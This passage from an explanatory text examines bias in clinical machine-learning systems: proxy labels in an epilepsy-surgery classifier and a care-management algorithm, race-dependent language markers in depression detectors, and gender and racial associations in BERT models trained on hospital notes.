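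Other opioid warnings may be wrong far more often. Epic, a large vendor of electronic records, supplies a score that predicts opioid abuse and overdose. *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested it on primary care patients in three health systems and found that only about 7% of those with high scores went on to abuse opioids or overdose. The score also had very low recall, so it missed many of the patients who did.

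The 2022 study recommends a confirmatory interview before anyone treats a SMART-AI flag as a finding. That would ease the conflict over thresholds, because a hospital could set a low threshold to miss fewer patients, then clear many of the mistaken flags through interviews. The order matters, though, because in Madison the alert reached the whole team before any interview, so a patient who was not misusing opioids would have had to correct an impression that staff had already formed.

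## An epilepsy surgery algorithm trained on unequal past care

Rush could check its opioid screener against a questionnaire, but no questionnaire can establish who would benefit from epilepsy surgery. Hospitals do know which patients had an operation, but a classifier trained on that history may learn to predict whom doctors chose for surgery instead of who needed it.

Epilepsy surgery usually removes or disconnects the part of the brain where seizures begin. Up to a third of children with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. Wissel, Greiner and colleagues report in *Automated, machine learning–based alerts increase epilepsy surgery referrals* that drugs alone then have less than a 10% chance of ending the seizures, while surgery raises the chance above 60%. Under American guidelines, as summarised in *Implementation of Machine Learning Pipelines for Clinical Practice*, doctors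 should consider a referral once two adequate trials of medication have failed. According to NEJM Journal Watch, only 1% of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy have surgery within two years.

Practical Neurology's *Study Uncovers Significant Disparities in Surgical Treatment for Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (2023) describes research on 18,292 children with drug-resistant epilepsy at 49 American hospitals between 2004 and 2020, of whom only 3,033 had brain surgery. Surgery was less likely for Black and Hispanic children than for non-Hispanic White children, and less likely for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those with private insurance. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since *Social Drivers of Health in Pediatric Epilepsy Surgery Access*, a 2026 abstract from Northern California, links public insurance and a city address to longer delays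 but found no significant association with race, language or income. However, it compared only 24 urban patients with 16 rural ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate racial gap.

Hospitals also disagree about whom to operate on. *Characteristics affecting decision to not offer epilepsy surgery following presurgical evaluation* covers 2,480 children evaluated at 29 specialist centres. The centres did not offer surgery to 21% of them, but that share was 10% or less at a quarter of the centres and 28% or more at another quarter. The label "had surgery" therefore reflects the family's insurance and the hospital's habits as well as the child's illness. It is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that a classifier learns to predict in place of the child's need for surgery.

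### How past operations became training data

Researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital built a classifier to find surgical candidates from the notes neurologists write after office visits. As Wissel and colleagues describe it, the method had four steps:

1. Take as positive examples the patients who had surgery to remove or disconnect brain tissue after at least two neurology visits. Take as negative examples the patients who had become seizure-free without surgery.
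2. Break their notes into sequences of one, two or three words, and keep those that best distinguish the two sets.
3. Fit a support vector machine, a method that finds a boundary between two sets of examples, and use it to score other patients.
4. Repeat the training every week as more patients qualify as examples.

Unequal past care could affect the scores in at least two ways. If surgeons had operated on few Black children, the program would have had few examples of how doctors describe a Black child who is a good candidate. Phrases more common in Black children's notes, perhaps about missed appointments or trouble with transport, would also have appeared mostly in negative examples, and the program could have counted them against surgery. Both problems could arise even if the notes never mentioned race. Weekly retraining might prolong them, since patients doctors refer after one week's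 scores can become positive examples later.

Using only seizure-free patients as negative examples gives some protection, because a child who still has seizures but was never referred is not among them. If the researchers had used every patient without an operation, each overlooked candidate would have entered the training data as someone who did not need surgery.

### Scores that did not vary with race

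The Cincinnati researchers published a test for racial bias in 2019. They trained the program on 1,097 notes from 443 patients, of whom 175 had had surgery and 268 had become seizure-free without it. Then they scored 8,340 notes from 3,776 patients whose suitability for surgery was unknown. The median age of these patients was nine. The researchers used multiple linear regression to estimate how each demographic characteristic related to the score with the others held constant.

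Race, gender and primary language had no detectable influence on the scores (P > .35 for all three). Scores were higher for patients over 18, those who travelled farther to the hospital and those with higher family incomes (P < .001 for each), as well as for those with public insurance (P < .01). The researchers thought these effects reflected which patients get referred to the hospital.

That explanation is plausible for distance, since a family is more likely to travel far to a specialist hospital for a severe case. Physician's Weekly reports a study of 185 patients referred for surgical evaluation elsewhere, in which those who travelled farther reached treatment sooner. The income effect is more worrying, because a family's income does not make a child's seizures easier to operate on. The insurance effect is contrary to the national pattern, in which children on Medicaid get less surgery.

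The income effect also complicates the finding on race, because the regression compared patients of different races whose families had similar incomes. If Black families at the hospital earned less on average, their children could still have had lower average scores, even though race made no difference after adjusting for income. The adjusted comparison is the right way to test whether the program uses race, or something close to it, as a signal. A parent who wants to know whether Black children are less likely to get an alert also needs the unadjusted comparison.

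### Equal scores and unequal need

The larger limitation is that the regression compared scores with demographics but not with need, because nobody knew which of the 3,776 patients should have surgery. In this respect it resembles a check for demographic parity. A good program would produce scores that don't vary with race if need were equal, but a program that fails to detect one group's greater need could produce them too.

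Suppose a clinic has 100 White and 100 Black patients who have not had surgery. The program flags ten patients in each group, eight of whom are good candidates. The invented figures below show two possibilities for the Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients, if need is equal | Black patients, if need is greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Patients flagged | 10 | 10 | 10 |
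| Good candidates flagged | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Good candidates missed | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A test that uses only the flags gives the same result either way, and so does a regression on the underlying scores if the average scores match.

Past inequality makes the last column a realistic worry. Patients leave the candidate pool when they have surgery. If doctors have already operated on most White candidates but on fewer Black ones, a larger share of the remaining Black patients will need surgery. A program that tracked need would then score them higher on average, so equal scores would suggest that it was not tracking need properly. It is unknown whether Cincinnati's patients fitted this description.

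To find out, specialists would have to review a random sample of charts from each group, including those of patients with low scores, and decide who was a good candidate without seeing the program's output. The review would have to be large, because a handful of candidates is too few to compare recall by race. In an earlier validation in the clinic, the program's recall was 80%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 29% to 99%, roughly the interval one gets from finding four candidates out of five.

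### What the alerts changed

In a trial published in 2023, Wissel and colleagues tested whether the program's alerts led to more referrals. Between April 2017 and April 2019, the program screened 4,858 patients before their appointments at 14 clinic sites and classified 284 (5.8%) as potential candidates. The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of these patients to have an alert sent to their neurologist or nurse practitioner, by email or through the electronic record. The other 96 received usual care, but 16 of them moved to the alert group at a later visit, bringing it to 204.

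Doctors referred 20 of the 204 patients in the alert group (9.8%) and 3 of the 96 in the control group (3.1%). Nine patients in the alert group and none in the control group later had surgery. The estimated effect was about a threefold increase in referrals, but it was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 10.8. The reported P value of .03 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only whether alerts increase referrals. The more usual two-sided test would give about .06, above the conventional limit of .05. The researchers also changed the analysis after the trial ended to include referrals made at later visits. The alerts probably increased referrals, but the evidence from this trial is not conclusive.

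The trial provides much less evidence about whether the alerts helped every group. Across the whole trial, doctors referred 18 of 239 White patients (8%) and 3 of 29 Black patients (10%). They referred about 8% of both privately and publicly insured patients. The differences were not statistically significant. But these figures combine patients with and without alerts, so they don't measure the effect of an alert in any group. Only seven of the Black patients started in the control group, too few for a useful comparison. The published breakdown by race also covers only the 284 patients the program selected, so it leaves out any Black child whom the program wrongly scored too low.

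Even if the score is fair, doctors still decide whether to refer a patient. During the first year, the researchers asked why doctors had not referred 109 of the patients they received alerts about. For 49, the epilepsy did not meet the definition of drug resistance. Doctors had considered surgery for another 40 but put off the discussion, and 8 patients or families had declined it. Unequal treatment could return through decisions to wait, but the researchers did not report those decisions by race.

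The alert called the patient "a possible candidate for epilepsy surgery", which carries little of the stigma of an opioid flag. About three in four flags were wrong in the earlier validation, but the main consequence of a wrong flag is a conversation. The harm to fear from this program is therefore almost entirely allocative, and it falls on the candidates the program misses. They could still reach a surgeon through an ordinary referral, but access to those referrals was already unequal.

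A more recent study, *Epilepsy surgery candidate identification with artificial intelligence* (2025), used a different model to rank the patients of an epilepsy clinic over 12 months. Staff reviewed the charts of the top 5%. Of these patients, 53.3% met the criteria for a surgical evaluation, and 20% had a referral within a month. The summary of its results mentions no control group, so it is unclear how many of those referrals would have happened without the model. It also gives no results by race or insurance. Tests in working clinics remain rare. *AI enabled decision support systems in epilepsy surgery a scoping review* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 145 studies and found that most relied on small datasets from a single hospital.

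### When cost stands in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented case of a proxy label leading to patients being denied care, although the algorithm did not use text. American health systems used this commercial product to choose patients for care management, which offers extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Its inputs were insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnosis codes, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

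The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They asked whether the score was calibrated, which they wrote as

E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

where *R* is the risk score and *Y* is an outcome. In words, patients with the same score should have the same average outcome whatever their race. When *Y* was cost, this was nearly true. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. When *Y* was illness, it was false. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

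The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The average difference was $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in medicine, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A program that predicts cost correctly must therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, and a more accurate program would reproduce the gap more closely.

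To estimate the effect on care, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A comparison of average scores like the one in Cincinnati would have missed all of this, because the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average White patient at the 50th. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. A check for demographic parity might therefore have suggested that the program favoured them, even though it selected too few of them relative to their need.

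Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But laboratory results showed the same disparity. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same bands would have raised Black patients' share to 26.9%.

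Leaving race out of an algorithm's inputs does not prevent disparities. Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, reviewed 17 studies of 18 algorithms, 14 of which did not use race. The studies linked 13 of the 18 to disparities that persisted or grew, so at least nine of those 13 did not use race.

*Big data research is everyone's research*, a report by a commission of the International League Against Epilepsy, makes a related distinction between prediction and allocation. For example, even if a model predicted the risk of injury without bias, employers could use it to turn away people with drug-resistant epilepsy when they might have adapted the job instead.

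### Predicting something closer to need

A proxy label also distorts the usual measures of error. For a classifier trained on past operations, recall against that label is the share of patients who had surgery that the classifier finds. Patients who needed surgery but never had it do not count as misses. Setting separate thresholds to equalise this recall across groups could therefore leave a gap in how often the classifier finds patients who need surgery.

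The more direct remedy is to change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Of the patients ranked in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was only modestly worse at finding expensive patients: its top-ranked patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model. The models were otherwise about equally good at finding patients with high needs.

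A program could check each patient's notes against the referral guidelines for epilepsy surgery instead of looking for a resemblance to past surgical patients. *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* (Fennig, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used large language models to find surgical candidates, and such models could apply the guidelines directly. The result would still depend on what the notes contain. A child whose family can seldom get to a neurologist may have tried only one drug, and so will not qualify under the guidelines however bad the seizures are.

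## Depression detectors whose warning signs fit some groups better than others

Labels were the weak point of the epilepsy and care-management programs. Depression detectors can have better labels, since people can answer a questionnaire about their symptoms whether or not a doctor has treated them. Their problem is the text, because words associated with depression in one group may have little to do with it in another.

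Researchers build such a detector by collecting writing or transcribed speech from people whose depression they have already measured, then fitting a model that gives each feature of the language a weight. Some features are counts. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used program, counts how often a text uses words from fixed lists, such as first-person pronouns or negative emotion words. Other features are short phrases, "topics" (clusters of words that tend to occur together), and embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a passage).

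The best-known sign of depression in language is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Psychologists usually interpret it as self-focused attention, a preoccupation with one's own negative thoughts that can prolong low mood. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* calls the relationship weak but well replicated, and cites a meta-analysis suggesting that it holds equally across ages and genders, and in both speech and writing. Depressed people also use more words such as "hurt", "alone" and "hate". These crude signs work surprisingly well. In the meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, models that used word lists had a pooled accuracy of 86%, compared with 74% for more complex or hybrid models.

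### Signs that held for White participants only

In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) trained classifiers on two sets of Twitter users, half of whom had posted that they had been diagnosed with depression. In the smaller set, of 950 users, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger set, of 2,800, women of colour had the highest score (0.91) and men of colour the lowest (0.45). The lowest-scoring group differed between the sets, so some of the gap probably came from who happened to be in the data. The training portion of the smaller set contained no Hispanic men.

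Aguirre and colleagues also counted first-person pronouns, grouping "I" and "we" together. In the smaller dataset, depressed people of colour used these pronouns no more than other people of colour did, and the same was true of men of colour in the larger dataset. But the researchers had to infer each user's race from the words in their tweets, and they kept only the high-confidence predictions. Their groups may therefore over-represent people whose wording fit the prediction program's patterns for their race.

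Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, asked people their race instead. Volunteers shared their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire on depression severity. From 2,121 people with at least 300 words of posts, the researchers selected 434 Black and 434 White participants with similar ages and the same balance of men and women. The two groups wrote similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 and 14,300 words.

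Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among White participants but not among Black participants, who used "I" more overall. The researchers also examined 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, correlated with severity only among White participants. The study found no significant difference by race for the other 18, so the two groups may share many signs of depression.

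The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual severity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

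Training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for them. That model did somewhat better on White participants (0.20) than on Black participants (0.13). With 434 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference, but it is very unlikely to produce the difference between 0.39 and 0.13. Models that used embeddings from BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern.

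The study did not count missed cases, although press coverage such as Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* described the danger that way. A low correlation can also mean that a model flags people who are not depressed. If a model treats "I" as a warning sign, and Black users write "I" more often whether or not they are depressed, that feature alone would raise their scores.

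"I" is an uncertain sign of depression in other languages too. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a Korean study, found no link between "I" and severity, perhaps because Korean speakers often omit the subject of a sentence. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that students with symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns, but only when recalling negative memories. Negative emotion words may be a more consistent sign across languages. Depressed speakers used them more often in the Korean and Chinese studies and in *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, which compared speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia.

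### Why more data may not close the gap

Suppose a detector flags anyone whose use of "I", written *x*, exceeds a threshold *t*. If *x* has no connection with depression in some group, then in that group

P(*x* > *t* | depressed) = P(*x* > *t* | not depressed)

The left side is recall and the right side is the false positive rate. If 30% of the group exceed the threshold, the detector finds 30% of the group's depressed people and wrongly flags 30% of those who are not depressed. Setting a separate threshold for each group, the simplest correction for the opioid screener, would therefore equalise recall here only by flagging people in this group more or less at random.

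Adding data makes the weights of a model trained on few people more accurate, but it won't make a feature useful for a group in which its true weight is zero. To detect depression better in that group, the model needs other features that do vary with depression there. Rai and colleagues suggest that these could be other kinds of words, or things that text doesn't capture, such as tone and rate of speech.

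Aguirre and colleagues' experiments suggest that both problems were present. When they trained on equal numbers of people from each group, errors remained higher for people of colour than for White users. Yet scores for the smaller groups kept improving as they added people from the larger ones, so the groups must have had some signs in common. Balancing the larger dataset evenly cut the gap in F1 between White men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20, but mostly because the score for White men fell by 0.15, while the score for men of colour rose by 0.03. Balancing it to match one national estimate of who has depression worked better, and raised the score for men of colour by 0.11.

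### Small samples, questionnaires and self-presentation

The gap in the Facebook study might have other causes. Four hundred people is a small sample for a model with thousands of features. Sample size alone does not explain the gap, because the model trained on White participants had about as much text and did far better. But a group whose signs of depression are rarer or more varied may need more examples before a model can learn them. The study also matched participants only on age and gender, so differences in income, education or region could account for part of what looks like an effect of race. Rai and colleagues' claim that their design ruled out other variables is therefore too strong.

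Another possibility is that the questionnaire works less well for Black participants. Random error in a questionnaire weakens its correlations with other measures, which scale with the square root of its reliability. Random error alone could reduce the correlation from 0.39 to 0.13 only if the PHQ-9 were about one-ninth as reliable for Black participants as for White ones, which is hard to believe. Rai and colleagues cite two American studies in which the items worked similarly across racial groups, and *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found the same for 23,182 people of six ethnic origins in the Netherlands.

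Such tests check whether the answers fit together in the same way in each group, not whether they match a clinician's judgement. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* checked a questionnaire other than the PHQ-9 against clinicians' judgement in people who have trouble identifying and describing their feelings. In this group, the questionnaire ranked depressed people below people without depression more often than above. A self-report measure can therefore fail badly in one group, although nobody has shown that the PHQ-9 does so for any racial group.

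The Twitter labels are more doubtful. Aguirre and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black and Hispanic people were less likely than White people to receive treatment for depression. People with depression who never see a doctor have no diagnosis to post about, so some may be among the "healthy" controls. A posted diagnosis is therefore a proxy label, like past surgery.

People also choose what to show on Facebook, where relatives and colleagues may be reading. Rai and colleagues mention reports that depressed people hold back negative emotions in communities that stigmatise mental illness. If that happened here, the posts lacked the signs, and collecting more posts would not help, though an interview might.

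*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used interview transcripts to compare Mental-RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on writing about mental health, with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose large language model. Mental-RoBERTa found 71% of the depressed White participants, 46% of the depressed African American participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of depressed people it flags and the share of people without depression it leaves unflagged, was nearly the same for African American (0.71) and White (0.75) participants. It missed a larger share of depressed African American participants but wrongly flagged a smaller share of those without depression, an imbalance that a different threshold could largely correct.

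GPT-4o-mini, given one labelled interview as an example, reversed the order, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. These results are evidence against the idea that depression leaves no trace in Black Americans' language, and are consistent with the trace being hidden on Facebook. But the interviews included only nine depressed African Americans and three depressed Hispanic people, so Mental-RoBERTa's 25-point recall gap between African American and White participants amounts to about two people.

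The same study shows that a model can have nearly equal recall across groups and still be a poor detector. When Junias and colleagues retrained Mental-RoBERTa with a penalty for unequal errors, recall rose to about 98% or more in every racial group, and the model scored almost perfectly on their fairness measure. But the balanced accuracies imply that it was also flagging roughly 85% of the people without depression.

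Gaps by age and language also persist in newer tests. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models equal amounts of English, Spanish and Dutch speech, balanced by age and gender. Performance still differed more consistently by age than by gender, and accuracy varied noticeably between languages. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o underestimated the severity of depression in 21.7% of cases in Chinese and 18.5% in English. Qwen3, though developed in China, also underestimated severity more often in Chinese (15.4%) than in English (12.4%).

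### A missed offer of help and a norm taken from one group

Few clinics yet seem to use depression detectors to decide whom to offer help, so the allocative harm from missed cases is still mostly potential. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024, identified none of their systems as being in routine care. But testing has moved closer to routine care. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, evaluated a model at an American organisation that insures and treats patients. The model analyses both the words and the sound of speech.

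Public health officials could also fail to help a whole community, even without screening individuals. Science News describes proposals to scan social media for spikes in depression across a population. If the program barely detects depression in Black users' posts, officials might not add services when depression rises among them.

Chatbots can affect who seeks help even when no clinic is involved. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tested ChatGPT-4o with the same description of a troubled friend in English and in Chinese. The model's average rating for how likely it was to recommend a therapist was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese.

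The way researchers define depressed language may cause representational harm. They have generally called "I" a marker of depression without limiting the claim to White Americans. This is an example of what Crawford called ex-nomination, and some would now call it erasure.

One reason to count this as a separate harm is that it could persist even if the allocation were completely fixed. If a clinic replaced the detector with the PHQ-9 for every patient, its therapists might still expect depressed people to dwell on themselves, and take a Black patient who does not talk that way less seriously. Rai and colleagues have a related worry about the psychological theory that self-focus helps cause or maintain depression. Self-focus may matter less, or not at all, in populations that researchers have historically left out.

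However, a weak correlation is not a claim about any group's standing. Corvi and colleagues require a representational harm to entrench a social hierarchy, and it is not obvious that a set of regression weights does so. Treating every gap in accuracy as erasure would also count the same missed patients twice, once as an allocative harm and once as a representational one. A gap would count as erasure even if one group's Facebook posts contained no trace of depression, in which case nobody could have written a better definition of the warning signs.

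These objections hold for the accuracy gap alone, but they are less convincing when applied to the way researchers have worked. Of the 201 studies in the review, 11 reported the race, ethnicity or cultural background of the people in their data, and 5 mentioned fairness between groups. A researcher who presents a marker as general without recording whose language it came from has left other groups out, whether or not the detector is less accurate for them. It is reasonable to call this erasure, although these studies do not measure whether it lowers anyone's standing.

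*Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) describes a pilot project that aimed to build a model that could understand the slang, metaphors and idioms Pidgin speakers use to describe distress, and ask the PHQ-9's questions in suitable language. But the list of symptoms behind those questions still comes from high-income countries.

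## A clinical language model tested for both harms at once

The depression studies measured how well detectors worked for each group but gave only indirect evidence of representational harm. A language model can provide more direct evidence, because anyone with a copy can check which words it links with which patients. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hurtful Words* for a model trained on hospital notes. They also built 57 classifiers on the same model and compared the classifiers' errors across groups.

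The model was a version of BERT, which is trained to predict missing words. A program hides some of the words in a passage, and BERT uses the words on both sides of each gap to give every word in its vocabulary a probability. The program then adjusts BERT's internal weights to make the hidden word more probable. After millions of these corrections, BERT gives "diabetes" a high probability in a sentence about insulin, and it has learned many other regularities in the text, including unwanted ones. It makes its predictions by turning each passage into embeddings, the lists of numbers that some of the depression detectors also used. Researchers build a classifier by feeding the embeddings to a smaller network and training it on patients whose diagnoses they know. The classifier may or may not use any given association stored in the embeddings.

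Zhang and colleagues started with SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Before this further training, they gave SciBERT a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent" and had it fill in where the patient was sent. SciBERT filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as "white" or "caucasian", and "prison" when the patient was described as "black", "african" or "african american". One example can't show how often the model behaves this way, but the association was there before any training on hospital notes.

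### Scoring an association

For a more systematic test, the researchers used an association score that Kurita and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It works as follows for hypertension (high blood pressure), which doctors often shorten to "htn":

1. Write a sentence in the style of the notes, such as "this is a 82 yo ___ with a discharge diagnosis of htn", with a gap for the patient's gender.
2. Hide the diagnosis as well, and record the probability that the model gives to a male word in the first gap. This is the prior, P(male).
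3. Put "htn" back and record the probability again. This is P(male | htn).
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio:

score = log [ P(male | htn) / P(male) ]

5. Do the same for female words, repeat with many versions of the sentence (10,800 for hypertension), and test whether the male and female scores differ.

Dividing by the prior corrects for a model's general bias toward male or female words. A positive score means mentioning the condition makes the word more likely.

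SciBERT's average scores for hypertension were 0.41 for male words and 0.44 for female words, not a significant difference. After training on the hospital notes, the scores were 0.44 for male words and −0.40 for female words. If the logarithms are natural, mentioning hypertension now typically raised the probability of a male word by about 55% and cut that of a female word by about a third. The researchers tested eight topics, including diabetes, HIV, addiction and "do not resuscitate" orders. Male and female scores differed significantly for two topics before the extra training and for seven after it, and male words scored higher in all seven.

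The larger number of men in the notes, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for the shift, can't be the whole explanation. Men were 55.8% of the patients with hypertension in the notes, but they were also about 56% of all patients in the database, so hypertension was about as common among the men as among the women. Dividing by the prior should have removed most of the effect of a general male majority. The model also linked mental illness with men, although women made up 51.6% of the patients with that label.

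*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2021) separates gender associations that agree with the medical literature from those that conflict with it. The researchers examined ClinicalBERT, another BERT model trained on the MIMIC-III notes, and BioWordVec, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed embedding. Anxiety and breast cancer were closer to female words, as the literature would suggest. Depression was closer to male words, although doctors diagnose it more often in women. The researchers warn that conflicting associations could mislead a classifier, but they did not build one to test this.

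### Fifty-seven predictions and three gaps

Zhang and colleagues built 57 classifiers. One used the first 48 hours of notes to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Another 28 used all of a patient's notes to predict diagnoses, covering 25 groups of conditions, such as pneumonia or shock, plus "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease". The other 28 predicted the same diagnoses from a single early note. The classifiers also received the patient's age and scores for how ill the patient was on admission.

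For each task, the researchers measured gaps between groups in the share of patients flagged (the parity gap), in recall, and in specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. When there were more than two groups, they compared each group with the one that differed from it most. They called a gap significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the number of tasks with a significant gap and, in brackets, the number in which the named group had the higher rate.

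| Group | Parity gaps | Recall gaps | Specificity gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25 (9) | 13 (8) | 20 (16) |
| English speakers | 17 (2) | 7 (2) | 9 (8) |
| White patients | 22 (18) | 4 (3) | 12 (2) |
| Black patients | 18 (13) | 5 (1) | 11 (2) |
| Hispanic patients | 18 (0) | 7 (0) | 20 (20) |
| Asian patients | 7 (7) | 8 (5) | 8 (4) |
| Medicare patients | 51 (47) | 33 (28) | 48 (3) |
| Medicaid patients | 31 (6) | 20 (4) | 30 (25) |

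The paper treats a group as favoured on parity or recall when its rate is higher. The classifiers flagged Black patients more often in 13 of the 18 tasks with a significant parity gap, but found a smaller share of their true cases in four of the five tasks with a significant recall gap. As with the care-management program, parity alone would suggest that the classifiers usually favoured Black patients.

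Both results can hold at once if a condition is more common in one group. Suppose 30 of 100 Black patients and 15 of 100 White patients have a disease, and a classifier finds 60% of the Black cases and 80% of the White ones. With no false positives, it flags 18 Black patients and 12 White patients, but misses 12 Black patients and 3 White ones. False positives can also raise the number of patients flagged in a group. In nine of the 11 tasks with a significant specificity gap, the classifiers wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not have the condition.

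The evidence on recall is weak, however. With 57 tasks, about three gaps would look significant by chance, and comparing each group with its most different counterpart makes false alarms more likely. The contrast between recall and parity remained after a correction for multiple testing, but Black patients had only two significant recall gaps, both to their disadvantage. They also had 14 significant parity gaps, about ten of them in their favour.

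For gender, the corrected results are hard to interpret. Men had the higher flag rate in 9 of 25 parity gaps before the correction and in about 15 of 23 after it. A correction should only remove findings, so at least one set of directions must be wrong. The claim that the classifiers detect men's illnesses more reliably than women's also holds in the uncorrected results but reverses in the corrected ones.

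The largest gaps were between insurance groups. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who are ill more often, and a classifier with a single threshold tends to find more of the cases in a group with generally high scores, so some of this gap may come from age. The labels are another weak point, because they came from billing codes that hospital staff assigned after the stay, and staff may have coded some groups less completely.

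No hospital used these classifiers to decide anyone's care, so the recall gaps show only a risk of allocative harm. The association scores covered only gender, so the study's evidence of representational harm by race is the sentence about prison, which came from SciBERT rather than the model behind the classifiers.

### An attempt to remove gender

If unwanted associations cause unequal errors, removing information about the group from the model might reduce both. Zhang and colleagues tried this with adversarial training. They trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from BERT's embeddings, while training BERT both to fill in missing words and to make the second network's predictions fail. In principle, this produces embeddings that are useful for predicting words but contain no information about gender.

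The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9. The number of significant parity gaps stayed at 25 and specificity gaps at 20. The classifiers' overall accuracy hardly changed.

The most likely reason is that the embeddings still contained gender information. When the researchers trained a new network on the altered embeddings, it identified gender with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before the treatment. (AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random patient of one gender above a random patient of the other, so guessing would give 0.5.) BERT had learned to keep the network it was trained against from identifying gender, but it had lost little of the gender information. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model with no gender information would treat men and women more equally.

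Results for other characteristics were no better. When the researchers tried to remove ethnicity, the number of significant parity gaps for Black patients rose from 18 to 24, and recall gaps from 5 to 7. When they tried to remove language, recall gaps stayed at 7 and parity gaps rose from 17 to 20.

Removing all gender-related information from the embeddings would have created a problem, because predictions based on them would then meet demographic parity even for diseases that are more common in one sex. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying the method while training each classifier, where it could aim for equal recall instead. They did not report new association scores for the altered model, so it is unknown whether the method weakened the link between men and hypertension.

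### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* reverses Zhang and colleagues' test. It starts from the patient's race and gender and measures the probability of words for behaviour, such as "agitated", "refused" or "agreed". It uses 98 sentences from the MIMIC-III notes and eight identities, combining four racial groups with two genders.

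To find where the associations come from, the audit also counts how often each word appears in notes about patients of each race and checks whether the model's preferences match. For example, "refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about White patients. Yet the model gives "refused" a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. The audit classifies this as a contradiction and attributes the association to the model itself. It reports contradictions in 21 of 32 significant findings, and in 12 of the 15 that concern Black patients. It therefore concludes that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to fix the problem.

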